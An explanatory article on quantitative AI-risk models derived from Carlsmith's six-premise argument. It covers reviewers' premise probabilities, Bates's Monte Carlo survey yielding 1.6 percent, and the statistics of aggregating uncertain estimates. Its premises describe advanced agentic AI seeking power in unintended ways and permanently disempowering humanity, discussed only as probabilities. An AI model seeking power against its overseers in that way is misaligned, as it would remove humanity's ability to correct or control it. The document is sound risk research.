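# Quantitative AI risk models built on Carlsmith's six-premise argument about power-seeking AI

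## The six-premise argument and the numbers later models inherited

Quantitative models of AI risk estimate the probability that advanced artificial intelligence will cause an existential catastrophe, which in this literature means human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. Because there are no past cases to count, modellers split the event into steps, ask people how likely each step is, and combine the answers. Each answer is a credence, a person's subjective probability that a statement is true, and two well-informed people can hold very different credences.

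Many of these models take their steps from *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021). Joseph Carlsmith then worked at Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that funds work on AI safety, on a team that examined the beliefs behind its giving. He set out an argument in six premises, gave each a probability, and multiplied the probabilities. All six premises concern the world by 2070, a date he chose because many readers, or their children, should live to see how the claims turn out.

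The argument is about what Carlsmith calls APS systems, which have advanced capability, agentic planning and strategic awareness. Advanced capability means outperforming the best humans at some set of tasks that confer real power today, such as scientific research, engineering, hacking, political strategy or persuasion. Agentic planning means making and carrying out plans in pursuit of objectives, using a model of the world. Strategic awareness means that the planner's model is good enough to represent the effects of gaining or keeping power over humans. AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, plans but has no strategic awareness, because its model covers only the game. A text predictor that writes an excellent business plan on request does not count as a planner unless it produces the plan to further an objective of its own. The definition does not require human-level ability at every task. Carlsmith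 deliberately set a low bar and accepted that some systems above it might pose little threat.

In plain words, the premises are:

1. It becomes possible and financially feasible to build APS systems.
2. There are strong incentives to build and deploy them.
3. It is much harder to build APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways, on any input they would meet in use, than to build ones that would do so but still look attractive to deploy.
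4. Some deployed APS systems do seek power in unintended ways, and together cause more than $1 trillion of damage (in 2021 dollars).
5. Some of this power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity.
6. That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe.

Each probability after the first is conditional on the earlier premises being true. For example, the number for premise 4 is the probability of trillion-dollar damage if premises 1 to 3 are true.

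Carlsmith gave premise 1 a credence of 65 percent, drawing on Open Philanthropy's forecasting studies and on expert opinion. He gave premise 2 80 percent, with most of the remaining 20 percent covering futures in which collections of specialised programs do the valuable work and there is little need for strategically aware planners. He was more hesitant about premise 3, which he put at 40 percent. He thought it would be very difficult to build a system that would never seek power under any circumstances, but the premise concerns only the circumstances a system will actually meet, and he found that difficulty much harder to judge. He gave premise 4 65 percent because somebody probably deploys a bad system in a world that satisfies premises 2 and 3, though smaller accidents might serve as warnings first. He gave premise 5 40 percent because a trillion dollars of damage, roughly six Hurricane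 Katrinas, is far short of humanity losing control of the planet. He put premise 6 at 95 percent but said he hadn't thought about it much.

Multiplied together:

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051

That is the 5 percent the report became known for. The first four premises multiply to 13.5 percent, so Carlsmith's figures imply about a one-in-seven chance of trillion-dollar damage from power-seeking AI by 2070. They also imply that the world recovers in more than half of those cases.

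In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note to the report that raised his total to more than 10 percent, but he left the six premise probabilities from April 2021 unchanged. Multiplying those probabilities therefore gives his old total, which he no longer holds.

### What the multiplication assumes

The arithmetic rests on the chain rule of probability. For six statements, the probability that all of them are true equals

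P(1) × P(2 | 1) × P(3 | 1, 2) × … × P(6 | 1, …, 5)

where the upright bar means "given". The rule is exact, and it does not require the premises to be independent of one another. It does require every number to be truly conditional on everything before it. If someone answers a later question as though the earlier ones were still open, the product comes out wrong, and usually too low.

On Carlsmith's figures, the chance that premises 1 to 5 are all true is about 5.4 percent. A respondent who reads premise 5 without its condition, as a forecast that AI will disempower humanity by 2070, might enter that 5.4 percent instead of Carlsmith's 40. This would count the doubts about premises 1 to 4 twice and lower the total from 5.1 percent to 0.7 percent. The mistake is easy to make because writers often leave out the conditions in ordinary prose. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*,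 treats the six premises as a leading formulation of the argument and restates them as unconditional claims. This is harmless in a paper about the reasoning behind the premises, but the same wording would encourage the mistake in a survey or spreadsheet.

Even respondents who understand a premise's conditions may fail to imagine them. To answer premise 5 properly, they have to picture a world where AI systems have already caused a trillion dollars of damage after warnings were ignored, and consider what else is probably true of that world. Carlsmith listed this as one of three known problems with long arguments. The second is that people are reluctant to put any single step near certainty, so adding steps tends to lower the product whatever the truth. The third is that the conclusion can be true even when a premise is false. For example, somebody might build APS systems out of scientific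 curiosity, without strong incentives, or a system too limited to count as APS might seek power anyway. The product is therefore a lower bound on the risk from power-seeking AI, and Carlsmith would have added a percentage point or two to account for these other routes.

To check whether the argument's length affected the result, Carlsmith rewrote it with three premises, gave them probabilities of 65, 35 and 20 percent, and again got about 5 percent. He did not put much weight on this check because he was by then used to thinking in terms of six premises. He also noted that an argument with very few premises can hide how many things have to go wrong.

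Carlsmith was more open about how uncertain his inputs were than many who later quoted them. Using low and high values for each premise gave totals from about 0.1 to 40 percent, and his central estimate varied between 1 and 10 percent depending on his mood and the considerations he had in mind. He tried a rough simulation that sampled from ranges, which narrowed the spread a little but missed some of the correlations between premises. He also had doubts based on what forecasters call the outside view, a judgement from how similar cases turned out. Detailed visions of the future are generally wrong, and most of the people he discussed the subject with already worried about it. He tried to allow for both in his six probabilities, so a modeller who uses them and then discounts further for general scepticism is partly discounting twice.

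### The reviewers' chains

Open Philanthropy asked outsiders to review the draft and give their own probability for each premise. In its review form, *Alignment report reviewer questions*, it requested rough probabilities, explaining that even these are better than words such as "plausible" or "significant risk". Twelve reviews are public, and an academic economist wrote another but kept it private. Nine of the twelve public reviewers gave a probability for every premise: Leopold Aschenbrenner, Ben Garfinkel, Daniel Kokotajlo, Ben Levinstein, Eli Lifland, Neel Nanda, Christian Tarsney, David Thorstad and an anonymous software engineer. All figures in the table below are percentages. The "product" column multiplies the premise probabilities in each row, for comparison with the total the reviewer stated.

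| | 1 Feasible | 2 Incentives | 3 Alignment hard | 4 Major damage | 5 Disempowerment | 6 Catastrophe | Product | Stated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith | 65 | 80 | 40 | 65 | 40 | 95 | 5.1 | 5 |
| Aschenbrenner | 25 | 80 | 40 | 65 | 20 | 50 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Garfinkel | 30 | 80 | 15 | 50 | 30 | 75 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Kokotajlo | 77 | 90 | 75 | 90 | 95 | 98 | 44 | 65 |
| Levinstein | 75 | 65 | 65 | 80 | 50 | 90 | 11 | 12 |
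| Lifland | 65 | 90 | 75 | 90 | 80 | 95 | 30 | 30 |
| Nanda | 65 | 50 | 70 | 63 | 64 | 98 | 9 | 9 |
| Tarsney | 55 | 80 | 50 | 40 | 50 | 80 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Thorstad | 75 | 20 | 0.1 | 30 | 0.5 | 98 | 0.00002 | 0.00002 |
| Anonymous engineer | 90 | 50 | 80 | 10 | 90 | 70 | 2.3 | 2 |

The stated totals range from 0.00002 percent to 65 percent. Including Nate Soares, who did not use the six steps, raises the top of the range to more than 77 percent. The median of all twelve is about 3 percent and the mean is about 17 percent, so the choice of average affects the summary figure more than most of the individual answers do.

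Reviewers differed most over whether alignment is hard (0.1 to 80 percent) and whether the damage would scale to full disempowerment (0.5 to 95 percent). Thorstad gave the lowest estimate for both. Without Thorstad, the widest proportional gap is on premise 4, where the engineer gave 10 percent out of optimism that warning shots and feedback would prevent a major failure. Reviewers differed least on whether permanent disempowerment would be a catastrophe, though Aschenbrenner gave 50 percent because he thought the values of uncorrected systems might be only subtly off, or better than ours.

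Aschenbrenner and Carlsmith give the same probabilities for premises 2, 3 and 4. Aschenbrenner's probabilities for the other three are lower, though none is extreme. Because the six probabilities are multiplied, these differences compound, and Aschenbrenner's total is a tenth of Carlsmith's.

Thorstad's row reflects a different sort of disagreement. In a 2026 paper, Thorstad argues that although power is useful for many goals, it does not follow that agents with those goals would pursue it to the point of disempowering humanity, any more than the usefulness of money shows that most people would rob a bank if they could get away with it. Premises 3 and 4 both draw on the stronger claim that such agents would go that far. This makes the conditional answers awkward to give, because somebody who puts 0.1 percent on premise 3 must suppose that it is true, and so that a main reason for optimism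 has failed, before answering premises 4 and 5. We cannot tell from the numbers alone whether 30 and 0.5 percent fully allow for that.

Three reviewers did not give estimates for all six premises. David Wallace gave no figure for premise 6. An anonymous computer scientist skipped premise 3, had reservations about the definition of an APS system, and put the total below 0.001 percent. Soares replaced the six premises with three estimates: 85 percent for feasibility, 95 percent for something like premise 3 given only feasibility, and 95 percent for existential catastrophe given both. Soares's *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* praises the report as clear and well reasoned but calls its 5 percent estimate much too low. Soares suspected that splitting the argument into six premises itself produces low numbers, and held that catastrophe happens unless many things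 go right. Kokotajlo shared the worry about many-stage arguments but estimated every premise, then gave a total of 65 percent even though those estimates multiply to 44 percent. Lifland also estimated every premise but objected that the argument directs attention to avoiding disaster, when the safer question is how humanity reaches a state in which disaster is very unlikely.

The people most inclined to distrust the decomposition mostly thought the risk was high. A later modeller who keeps only the complete rows drops Soares's estimate, the highest of the twelve. Recomputing the totals from the premises lowers Kokotajlo's estimate by a third.

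Open Philanthropy also recommended a $231,000 contract with the forecasting company Good Judgment for reviews by superforecasters, people with a strong record of accurate predictions. Carlsmith reported their median answers in October 2023. They were 80, 90 and 58 percent on the first three premises, all higher than his, and 25, 5 and 40 percent on the last three, all much lower. The overall figure was 1 percent.

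### Three degrees of reuse

Carlsmith's argument was easy for others to reuse because its steps were explicit and numbered, and he encouraged readers to substitute their own figures. Rohin Shah, writing in the Alignment Newsletter, chose his numbers without looking at Carlsmith's and got 3 percent, then decided his figure for the fourth premise was too low and raised the total to about 4 percent. The reviews added a dozen sets of estimates in a single format, and later modellers fitted probability distributions to them. These estimates are hard to compare, however. Carlsmith warned that people who disagree about a premise may be interpreting it differently, and the report doesn't quantify how strong "strong incentives" must be. Two reviewers who assign 50 and 90 percent to premise 2 may disagree about the future or about what "strong" means.

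Later models draw on the argument to different degrees, and it helps to sort them by what they take.

Some later models keep Carlsmith's premises as their steps, perhaps splitting or merging a few, and change where the numbers come from or how they combine. Shah's exercise is the simplest example. Readers can compare the output of these models directly with the estimates of Carlsmith and his reviewers, provided each probability is still conditional on the same events.

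Other models start with their own structure and map it onto the premises. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023), though not a quantitative model, does the same in an appendix table that pairs its claims with Carlsmith's, and it notes that the two sets are close but not identical. One of its claims, that some systems will know they are AI systems and whether they are in training or deployment, has no exact counterpart among the six premises. With a model of this kind, a researcher cannot simply reuse a reviewer's 40 percent on premise 3 for the matching claim, because the two may describe slightly different events.

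The calculations most loosely connected to Carlsmith's argument use his final probability, 5 or 10 percent, as their chance of catastrophe, without the reasoning behind it. They usually also omit the date, the restriction to power-seeking systems and the range from 0.1 to 40 percent.

A model that only multiplies the probabilities of several steps leading to disaster belongs in none of these groups. Chains of conditional probabilities are much older than Carlsmith's report, and a similar structure does not make his reviewers' numbers valid inputs to another model.

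### How the 2021 inputs have aged

By late 2026, the first two premises are the most visibly out of date. Carlsmith's 65 percent credence in premise 1, that all three properties of an APS system will become feasible together by 2070, now looks low. It rested partly on the forecasts available in April 2021, when the public forecasting platform Metaculus had a median date of 2038 for the first publicly known artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with roughly human-level abilities across the board. In April 2025, the medians on Metaculus and on Manifold, a prediction market, were 2031, according to *Thoughts on AI 2027* (2025), an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned of AI takeover. In September 2026, OpenAI head Sam Altman described current models as "superhuman in many of their capabilities" in Axios' *Here's how AI could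 kill us all* (2026). Superhuman ability at some powerful tasks is one of the three APS properties.

Premise 2 has moved in the same direction. Carlsmith gave it a 20 percent chance of being false because the economy might run on specialised tools, and in 2021 he thought existing systems either didn't plan in his sense or lacked strategic awareness. By November 2025 he was describing a job that would involve increasingly dangerous and superhuman AI agents, built under unprecedented commercial and geopolitical pressure.

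Setting premises 1 and 2 to 100 percent and leaving the rest unchanged gives 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95, or 9.9 percent, not quite double the original. But the later estimates should be updated too. In explaining his 40 percent on premise 3, Carlsmith remarked that fifty years is a long time to make progress on controlling what AI systems want. If APS systems arrive in the 2020s or early 2030s, most of that time is lost, so the estimate for premise 3 should rise along with the one for premise 1.

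The 2070 horizon has also become much less useful as a cut-off. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, proposed in July 2026 that the world deliberately slow down and put off superintelligence until 2040. Even that delayed date falls thirty years before Carlsmith's window closes. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10 percent, in remarks quoted in Fox Business' *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'*, though he called the risk from present models low. His estimate covers a narrower event than Carlsmith's and about a fifth of the time, yet it is twice Carlsmith's 2021 probability. One worried insider's estimate is weak evidence about the true risk, but the comparison shows how poorly an estimate "by 2070" now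 matches the ones people are making.

Carlsmith's later estimates have become higher and less specific. When he announced a shorter version of the report for an Oxford University Press volume, he put the risk at more than 10 percent within his lifetime. His newest figure, in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025), is a "significant (read: double-digit)" probability that the technology being built by companies like Anthropic destroys humanity's entire future. He gave no time frame or breakdown by premise, so modellers who want his probabilities for all six premises still have only the 2021 set.

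## Sampling from survey answers: the 1.6 percent estimate

In October 2022 Alex Bates, who has a background in health economics and posts online as Froolow, surveyed 42 people for the essay *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* (2022), asking how likely they thought each step was in a modified version of Carlsmith's argument. Bates then combined their answers at random 5,000 times instead of multiplying one figure per step. Multiplying the average answers gives an 18.7 percent chance that AI escapes human control and causes an existential catastrophe. Bates's headline figure from the random combinations was 1.6 percent.

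### From one model to 42 respondents

Bates first looked for models to build on in the archives of the Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong, two discussion sites where much of the argument about AI risk takes place. To qualify, an author had to set out the steps to catastrophe, show how they connect, and put a probability on each. Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* did not qualify because it gives no such probabilities. The search found eleven sets of estimates, one from Carlsmith's report and ten from reviews that reused its steps.

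Bates also asked forum readers what the search had missed. In the thread *Questions on databases of AI Risk estimates* (2022), Nuño Sempere suggested Michael Aird's database of existential risk estimates and Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR), a project to map the disputed questions about AI risk in modelling software. Readers supplied about twenty estimates of single steps but no other complete model with numbers.

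Bates could not use the reviewers' figures unchanged, because Bates was answering a different question. The Future Fund, a grantmaker whose prize competition Bates was entering, wanted the probability of catastrophe from loss of control assuming somebody builds AGI, which it had put at 15 percent. Bates therefore dropped Carlsmith's first premise, that APS systems become feasible, and the requirement that the catastrophe happen by 2070. Bates also added a step to separate loss of control from deliberate misuse, so the chain still had six steps.

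*AI Risk Microdynamics Survey* (Froolow, 2022), posted on 9 October, invited readers to fill in a ten-minute form. Forty-two people did, and 14 of them described themselves as full or marginal experts. They answered several weeks before ChatGPT was released. The table gives the average answers in percent, with each question conditional on the ones above it.

| Step in the survey | Carlsmith's premise | All 42 | 14 experts |
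|---|---|---|---|
| Strong incentives to build AGI and use it for real-world tasks | 2 | 97.2 | 95.1 |
| Aligned AGI is at first much harder to build than misaligned AGI that looks attractive to deploy | 3 | 72.8 | 75.6 |
| Nobody deliberately gives AGI a task that would be catastrophic for humanity | new | 62.5 | 69.3 |
| AGI meets "high-impact" inputs that give it the power to do a lot of damage | 4 | 85.1 | 85.9 |
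| This scales to the permanent disempowerment of nearly all of humanity | 5 | 57.0 | 75.9 |
| That is an existential catastrophe | 6 | 87.2 | 91.1 |
| **Product of the six** | | **18.7** | **29.6** |
| Respondents' direct estimate of the overall risk | | 23.2 | 39.1 |

These averages are geometric means of odds. The method converts each probability to odds, multiplies the odds together, takes the nth root, where n is the number of answers, and converts the result back to a probability. For answers of 1 percent and 50 percent, the odds are 1 to 99 and 1 to 1, which gives an average of about 9 percent, whereas the simple mean is 25.5 percent. Bates preferred this average because it reflects the large gap in confidence between 99 percent and 99.99 percent, which barely affects a simple mean.

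The direct estimates are fairly close to the products, which Bates took as a sign that respondents were answering consistently. They are somewhat higher in both groups, as one would expect from Carlsmith's warnings about long chains of premises.

### How the steps differ from Carlsmith's

The survey questions describe slightly different events from Carlsmith's premises. Carlsmith's fourth premise requires a trillion dollars of actual damage, while Bates's version requires only that AGI gets the power to cause a lot of damage, which is much easier to satisfy. This also changes the fifth step. Carlsmith asks how likely disempowerment is after a disaster has happened, while Bates asks how likely it is once an AI has the opportunity to cause one. The survey's 57 percent and Carlsmith's 40 percent for that step are therefore estimates of different probabilities.

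The added step has a bigger effect on the total. Without it, the averages for all 42 respondents multiply to 29.9 percent instead of 18.7 percent. Bates included the step on the grounds that Carlsmith's chain does not distinguish misuse from loss of control. But Carlsmith's premises cover only unintended power-seeking, and he says in a note that he leaves out scenarios in which AI empowers the wrong people. The step may therefore subtract a risk that was never in the chain. It also treats misuse as an alternative to loss of control, although both could happen.

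Thomas Kwa, replying to *AI Risk Microdynamics Survey*, objected to the wording of the fifth question. Kwa had answered 70 percent, but gave a probability of more than 80 percent to a *sufficiently capable* misaligned AI disempowering humanity. Kwa thought the first AGI deployed would probably not be that capable, and that other systems might become powerful over the following days or years. A respondent could reasonably have answered for the first system or for the most dangerous one.

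Bates acknowledged other faults in the form. It did not tell respondents to assume that no other catastrophe happens first, so only some did. Respondents understood "alignment" in different ways. The form did not let them enter a range, although several explained that their real view had two peaks. It also did not tell them to assume that AGI arrives by 2070. Seven expected it later, but their answers did not differ noticeably from the rest.

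The data needed little cleaning. Bates changed answers of 0 and 100 percent to 1 and 99 percent, because absolute certainty has no usable odds. As a result, a respondent who typed 99.9 counts as more certain than one who typed 100.

### Drawing one answer per step

Bates took the sampling method from *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018), which examined why people find it puzzling that we see no other civilisations in a galaxy with so many stars. The usual reasoning relies on the Drake equation, which estimates the number of detectable civilisations by multiplying seven factors, from the rate of star formation to the lifespan of a civilisation. Most users enter a point estimate, a single number, for each factor.

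A toy example in the paper shows how point estimates can hide a substantial chance that a galaxy has no intelligent life. In the example, nine factors multiply to give the chance that intelligent life arises at a given star, and each factor could be anything from 0 to 0.2. Using the midpoint, 0.1, for all nine gives one chance in a billion per star, or about 100 civilisations in a galaxy of 100 billion stars, with almost no chance that the galaxy is empty. Repeatedly drawing each factor at random from its range instead gives an empty galaxy 21 percent of the time, because a few low draws make the product tiny. The average number of civilisations is still 100, but a minority of crowded galaxies accounts for most of it.

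For the actual Drake equation, Sandberg and colleagues picked one published estimate of each factor at random, multiplied them, and repeated the process. They called the results synthetic point estimates. The median was 100 civilisations and the mean was 53 million, but 30 percent of the estimates were below one.

Bates did the same with survey answers instead of published estimates. In each of 5,000 runs, Bates picked a random respondent's answer for the first step, another random respondent's answer for the second, and so on through all six, then multiplied the answers. This is Monte Carlo sampling, which means running a model thousands of times with inputs drawn at random from distributions. Here the distribution for each step is the list of answers people gave.

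Almost every run combines answers from different people. The 42 answers to each of six questions can be combined in about 5.5 billion ways, and only 42 of those combinations are the view of an actual person. A run might pair an optimist's answer on alignment with a pessimist's on disempowerment. This is reasonable if a person's answer to one question reveals little about their answers to the others, as the method assumes.

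Bates explained the effect on the total with a simple case. Four draws of 60 percent followed by one of 10 percent multiply to about 1.3 percent, and a sixth draw of 100 percent, the highest possible, leaves that total unchanged. A low answer can cut the product by a factor of ten or more, and six draws fairly often include one, so many runs end with a very small number.

### What the runs produced

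Roughly half of the runs gave a risk below 3 percent, the threshold the Future Fund had named for a major change to its view. About 38 percent of all runs fell in the lowest band of Bates's chart, and some gave a risk as low as one in a million. About 5 percent gave a risk of 50 percent or more.

The 1.6 percent is the geometric mean of odds over all 5,000 runs. The simple mean of the same runs is about 9.6 percent, and other forum users soon disputed which of the two is the right summary. Bates cared more about the spread of the results than about either mean, and concluded from it that we more likely than not live in a world where the risk is below 3 percent. A pessimist would add that anyone who learns we are not in such a world should become much more worried.

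Bates compared the answers drawn in "safe" runs, with a total below 3 percent, and "dangerous" runs, with a total above 35 percent, to find out which questions separate safe worlds from dangerous ones. Answers on incentives were similar in both, so they reveal little. An answer of 20 percent or less on the difficulty of alignment almost never appeared in a dangerous run. The most informative steps were misuse, with a dividing line at about 60 percent, and disempowerment, with one at about 50 percent. Bates set misuse aside and recommended research on disempowerment, which amounts to asking whether people could contain a misaligned AI with access to real resources. But Bates concludes that the best early way to tell the two kinds of world apart is to see whether alignment turns out to be easy.

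Bates set misuse aside because a misuse catastrophe would kill most of us anyway. A run that draws a low answer on the misuse step, meaning that somebody probably does order an AGI to do something catastrophic, gets a low total for loss of control. Some of the "safe" runs, those below 3 percent, therefore represent worlds in which AI is very dangerous because of misuse.

### The checks

Bates ran two alternative datasets through the same procedure. The first contained only the answers of the 14 self-described experts. For the second, Bates adapted the estimates of Carlsmith and his reviewers to the Future Fund's question by setting the first premise to 100 percent and multiplying the odds of every other answer by 1.5. Carlsmith's 40 percent on the difficulty of alignment, for example, becomes 50 percent. With these changes, Carlsmith's own figures multiply to about 15 percent, the same as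 the fund's estimate. Bates admitted that the only justification for the multiplier was that it produced this match.

In both cases 35 to 40 percent of runs were below 3 percent, compared with about half in the main analysis. The geometric means were higher than 1.6 percent, and the experts' was the highest. The distributions kept the same general shape, but they no longer supported the claim that a low-risk world is more likely than not. Bates had committed in advance to using the full survey as the main result and did so, though the adapted Carlsmith figures gave the middle estimate and would have looked neater.

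A further check applied the method to the original figures from Carlsmith and his reviewers, with the first premise and the 2070 date restored. Low-risk runs again far outnumbered high-risk ones, so the survey's flaws probably did not produce the skew.

Bates also tested whether the procedure itself produces low estimates. Bates made 20 copies of each of Carlsmith's six probabilities, changed each copy by no more than 1 percent, and sampled from those. The result was almost exactly Carlsmith's 5 percent, so the skew comes from disagreement among the answers. The test cannot show whether it is right to mix different people's answers, because mixing makes no difference when the inputs are this close together.

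The last check shortened the chain from six steps to four, in case six was too many. Bates merged disempowerment with existential catastrophe, reasoning that the first nearly guarantees the second. Bates also merged the step about building AGI and using it for real-world tasks with the step about high-impact inputs, reasoning that any AGI in real use will get access to powerful resources. The steps on alignment and misuse stayed separate. No runs gave one-in-a-million estimates any more and somewhat fewer gave very low ones, but the geometric mean hardly changed.

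Merging steps is a mild test of the model's structure, because a merged step is still the product of a respondent's two answers. The main change is that the sampling mixes different people's views a little less. The shorter model is also still conjunctive, so catastrophe requires every step to occur. A disjunctive model, in which any one of several routes is enough, would be a much stronger test, but Bates did not build one.

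### Experts, non-experts and containment

Experts and the full group gave similar answers to most questions. On the difficulty of alignment, they were less than three percentage points apart. They differed most on the fifth step, the probability that a misbehaving AI would go on to disempower humanity, which the full group put slightly above 50 percent and the experts put at about 75 percent.

Bates thought that this one difference drives almost all of the gap between the two totals, but the averages suggest it accounts for a little over half. Putting the experts' 75.9 percent into the full group's chain raises the total from 18.7 to 24.9 percent, compared with the experts' 29.6 percent. Most of the remaining gap comes from the misuse step, where the experts thought misuse less likely, which raises the chain's estimate of loss of control.

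Bates did not treat the experts as more reliable, because they were self-described and because people who find AI alarming are more likely to become experts in it. But Bates did conclude that arguments about why containment might fail would do more to persuade the public than further arguments about alignment. Non-experts already accept that alignment will be hard, but they seem to expect that a misaligned AI, roughly like a new virus, will get out and that somebody will then find a way to stop it.

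### Stated limits and advice to funders

Bates acknowledged that the essay's main result is about what a particular community believes. Respondents came from sites whose readers already take AI risk seriously, and if that community is wrong about the steps, the 1.6 percent estimate is wrong to the same degree.

Bates also called the method "incredibly brittle" to correlation between steps. For example, if the first AGI were a simulated human brain and this made alignment easy, the answer on when AGI arrives would carry information about the answer on alignment. Sampling the two separately would then produce combinations that make no sense. Bates tried some initial fixes and decided that the problem was not fatal but needed a better statistician. A third limit is that the chain describes a single AGI, and containing one system does not guarantee containing the next. Bates planned a second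 essay on the model's structure.

Bates thought individual readers had little need to change their minds. Few of them had claimed to know the risk to within a factor of ten, and a 1.6 percent chance that everyone is disempowered still justifies most of the work that a 10 percent chance would. For comparison, Bates said a person would have to think hard before donating bone marrow to a stranger if it carried a 1.6 percent risk of death.

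Bates also recommended that funders stop planning for a middling risk and prepare separate strategies for a high-risk and a low-risk world. In a high-risk world, it might be worth giving up much of AGI's economic benefit to prevent disaster. In a low-risk world, governments could handle AI roughly as they handle natural pandemics, relying mostly on good behaviour and responding with massive resources if something goes wrong. Bates therefore advised funders to spend much more on finding out which world we are in, since the answer could save trillions of dollars of unnecessary protection. Some of that money would go to research on individual steps, especially containment, and some to people like Aird who do the unglamorous work of compiling estimates.

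The case for two strategies is weaker than the case for the research because it depends on two assumptions. It treats each run as a possible world, but a run mixes several people's opinions. It also assumes that the 3 percent line marks worlds that are safe overall, but the line marks only worlds safe from loss of control. The value of better evidence on containment does not depend on either assumption. Bates thought the most important gap was in understanding how different model structures change the total, and expected MTAIR to fill it.

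## Whether doubt about the inputs lowers the risk

Bates took the drop from 18.7 percent to 1.6 percent to mean that the risk itself is lower than people had thought, because people find uncertain probabilities hard to reason about. If so, doubt makes us safer, and research that narrowed the doubt about each step would tend to raise the risk even if it found nothing alarming. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk*, a 2023 article that rebuilds Carlsmith's argument in the modelling program Analytica, presents this as a paradox and then shows that it is an illusion. A short piece of mathematics settles most of the dispute.

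### What sampling does to the mean and the median

Suppose a chain has two steps with probabilities x and y, and we are unsure of both. Write E[x] for the mean of x over all the values it might take. The covariance of x and y measures whether they tend to be high or low together:

cov(x, y) = E[(x − E[x]) (y − E[y])]

Multiplying out the brackets gives E[xy] − E[x]E[y], and rearranging gives

E[xy] = E[x] E[y] + cov(x, y)

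If learning the value of one step would not change our estimate of the other, their covariance is zero and the mean of their product equals the product of their means, however uncertain each step is. The same is true of six independent steps, because we can treat the product of the first two as one quantity, multiply it by the third, and so on.

Bates worked through a small case with a critic in the comments under the essay. A chain has two steps, and each is equally likely to have a probability of 3 percent or 33 percent. The four equally likely products are:

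| | Second step 3% | Second step 33% |
|---|---|---|
| First step 3% | 0.09% | 0.99% |
| First step 33% | 0.99% | 10.89% |

Three of the four outcomes are below 1 percent, and the median is 0.99 percent. The mean is 3.24 percent, which is also the product of the two steps' averages, 18 percent each. The median is lower because the low and high values don't offset each other in a product. Replacing 18 with 3 divides the product by six, while replacing it with 33 doesn't quite double it. The one large outcome, 10.89 percent, raises the mean above the median.

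The Analytica model shows the same thing with Carlsmith's own figures. The modellers put a probability distribution around each of his six estimates and widened all six equally on a log-odds scale (the logarithm of the odds). With no spread, the total was his original 5 percent. As the spread grew, the mean barely changed, but the median fell to about 0.75 percent and kept falling beyond the range they plotted.

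The estimated risk fell slightly when the modellers allowed for doubt about the inputs, but for a reason that has little to do with risk. They held the median of each input fixed, and on the scale they used, spreading a probability out around a fixed median pulls its mean towards 50 percent. Four of Carlsmith's six estimates are above 50 percent, so the product of the six fell. When the modellers held the means fixed instead, the decline disappeared.

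Their further claim that the median falls whatever the shape of the distributions is too strong. Suppose each of six steps has a 10 percent chance of being impossible and otherwise has a probability of 50 percent. The means multiply to 0.8 percent, but there is a 53 percent chance that all six steps are possible, so the median is higher, at 1.6 percent. The median falls when the doubt is mainly towards low values, as in Bates's survey, where a few respondents gave a step a far lower probability than the others did.

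### Why the Fermi paradox is different

Sandberg and colleagues' conclusion about alien civilisations still holds, because they asked how likely our galaxy is to contain no other civilisation we could detect. That question is about a quantile, a value (such as the median) with a given share of the distribution below it. Widening the inputs moves more of the distribution below one civilisation, which raises the chance that we are alone. The probability of an AI catastrophe is a mean, which widening the inputs does not change.

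A footnote in the Fermi paper helps explain the difference. If the expected number of civilisations is N, the chance that the galaxy has none is about e^−N. That chance is practically zero whether N is 100 or 10 million, but it is 99 percent when N is 0.01. Runs with an extremely crowded galaxy therefore lower the average chance of an empty galaxy no more than runs with a moderately crowded one, and cannot offset the many runs in which the galaxy is nearly certain to be empty.

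In Bates's model, by contrast, a run with a 60 percent risk adds sixty times as much to the overall risk as a run with a 1 percent risk, so a few high-risk runs can offset many low-risk ones.

Bates borrowed the blogger Scott Alexander's example, in which God flips a coin and creates either ten billion alien civilisations or none. The average of five billion is useless to somebody looking at an empty sky. A commenter replied that the example doesn't apply when the coin decides between probabilities. If God flips a coin to choose between a 3 percent and a 33 percent chance of extinction, our chance of extinction is 18 percent.

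### Which average to use

The simple mean of Bates's runs is 9.65 percent, above the Future Fund's 3 percent threshold, while the geometric mean of odds is 1.6 percent, below it. Whether the essay had answered the prize question therefore depended on the choice of average.

Bates's distribution rules out 1.6 percent as the overall probability. About 7.6 percent of the runs gave a risk above 35 percent. If each run represents a way the world might be, those runs alone add at least 0.076 × 0.35, or 2.7 percent, to the overall probability.

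An employee of the FTX Foundation, the charity behind the Future Fund, commenting in a private capacity, used a bet to argue against the geometric mean of odds. Coin A is fair. Coin B lands heads either 2 percent or 98 percent of the time, and nobody knows which. You win $80 if both land heads and lose $20 otherwise. Your chance of winning is either 1 percent or 49 percent, which averages to 25 percent, and at that chance the bet gains $5 on average. The geometric mean of odds gives about 9 percent, at which the bet loses $11 on average, so someone who used that figure would turn down a good bet.

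Bates conceded the coin example but not the general point. Bates saw no principled reason to prefer either average for the AI model, only a weak case for using the geometric mean of odds by default. The choice depended on whether the runs still resembled forecasts, which would favour the geometric mean, or had become more like outcomes, which would favour the simple mean.

Forecasters have argued about the same choice. *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* (2021) describes linear pooling, which takes a weighted arithmetic mean of several people's probabilities, as the most frequently used method and one that often outperforms more sophisticated methods. Logarithmic pooling takes a weighted geometric mean and rescales the results to add up to one. For a yes-or-no question with equal weights, this is equivalent to taking the geometric mean of the odds.

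The strongest evidence for the geometric mean of odds is its record with real forecasts. A forum user compared the methods on 847 resolved Metaculus questions, and the geometric mean of odds had an average squared error of 0.116, against 0.122 for the simple mean. Bates chose it because it is sensitive to how close an answer comes to certainty.

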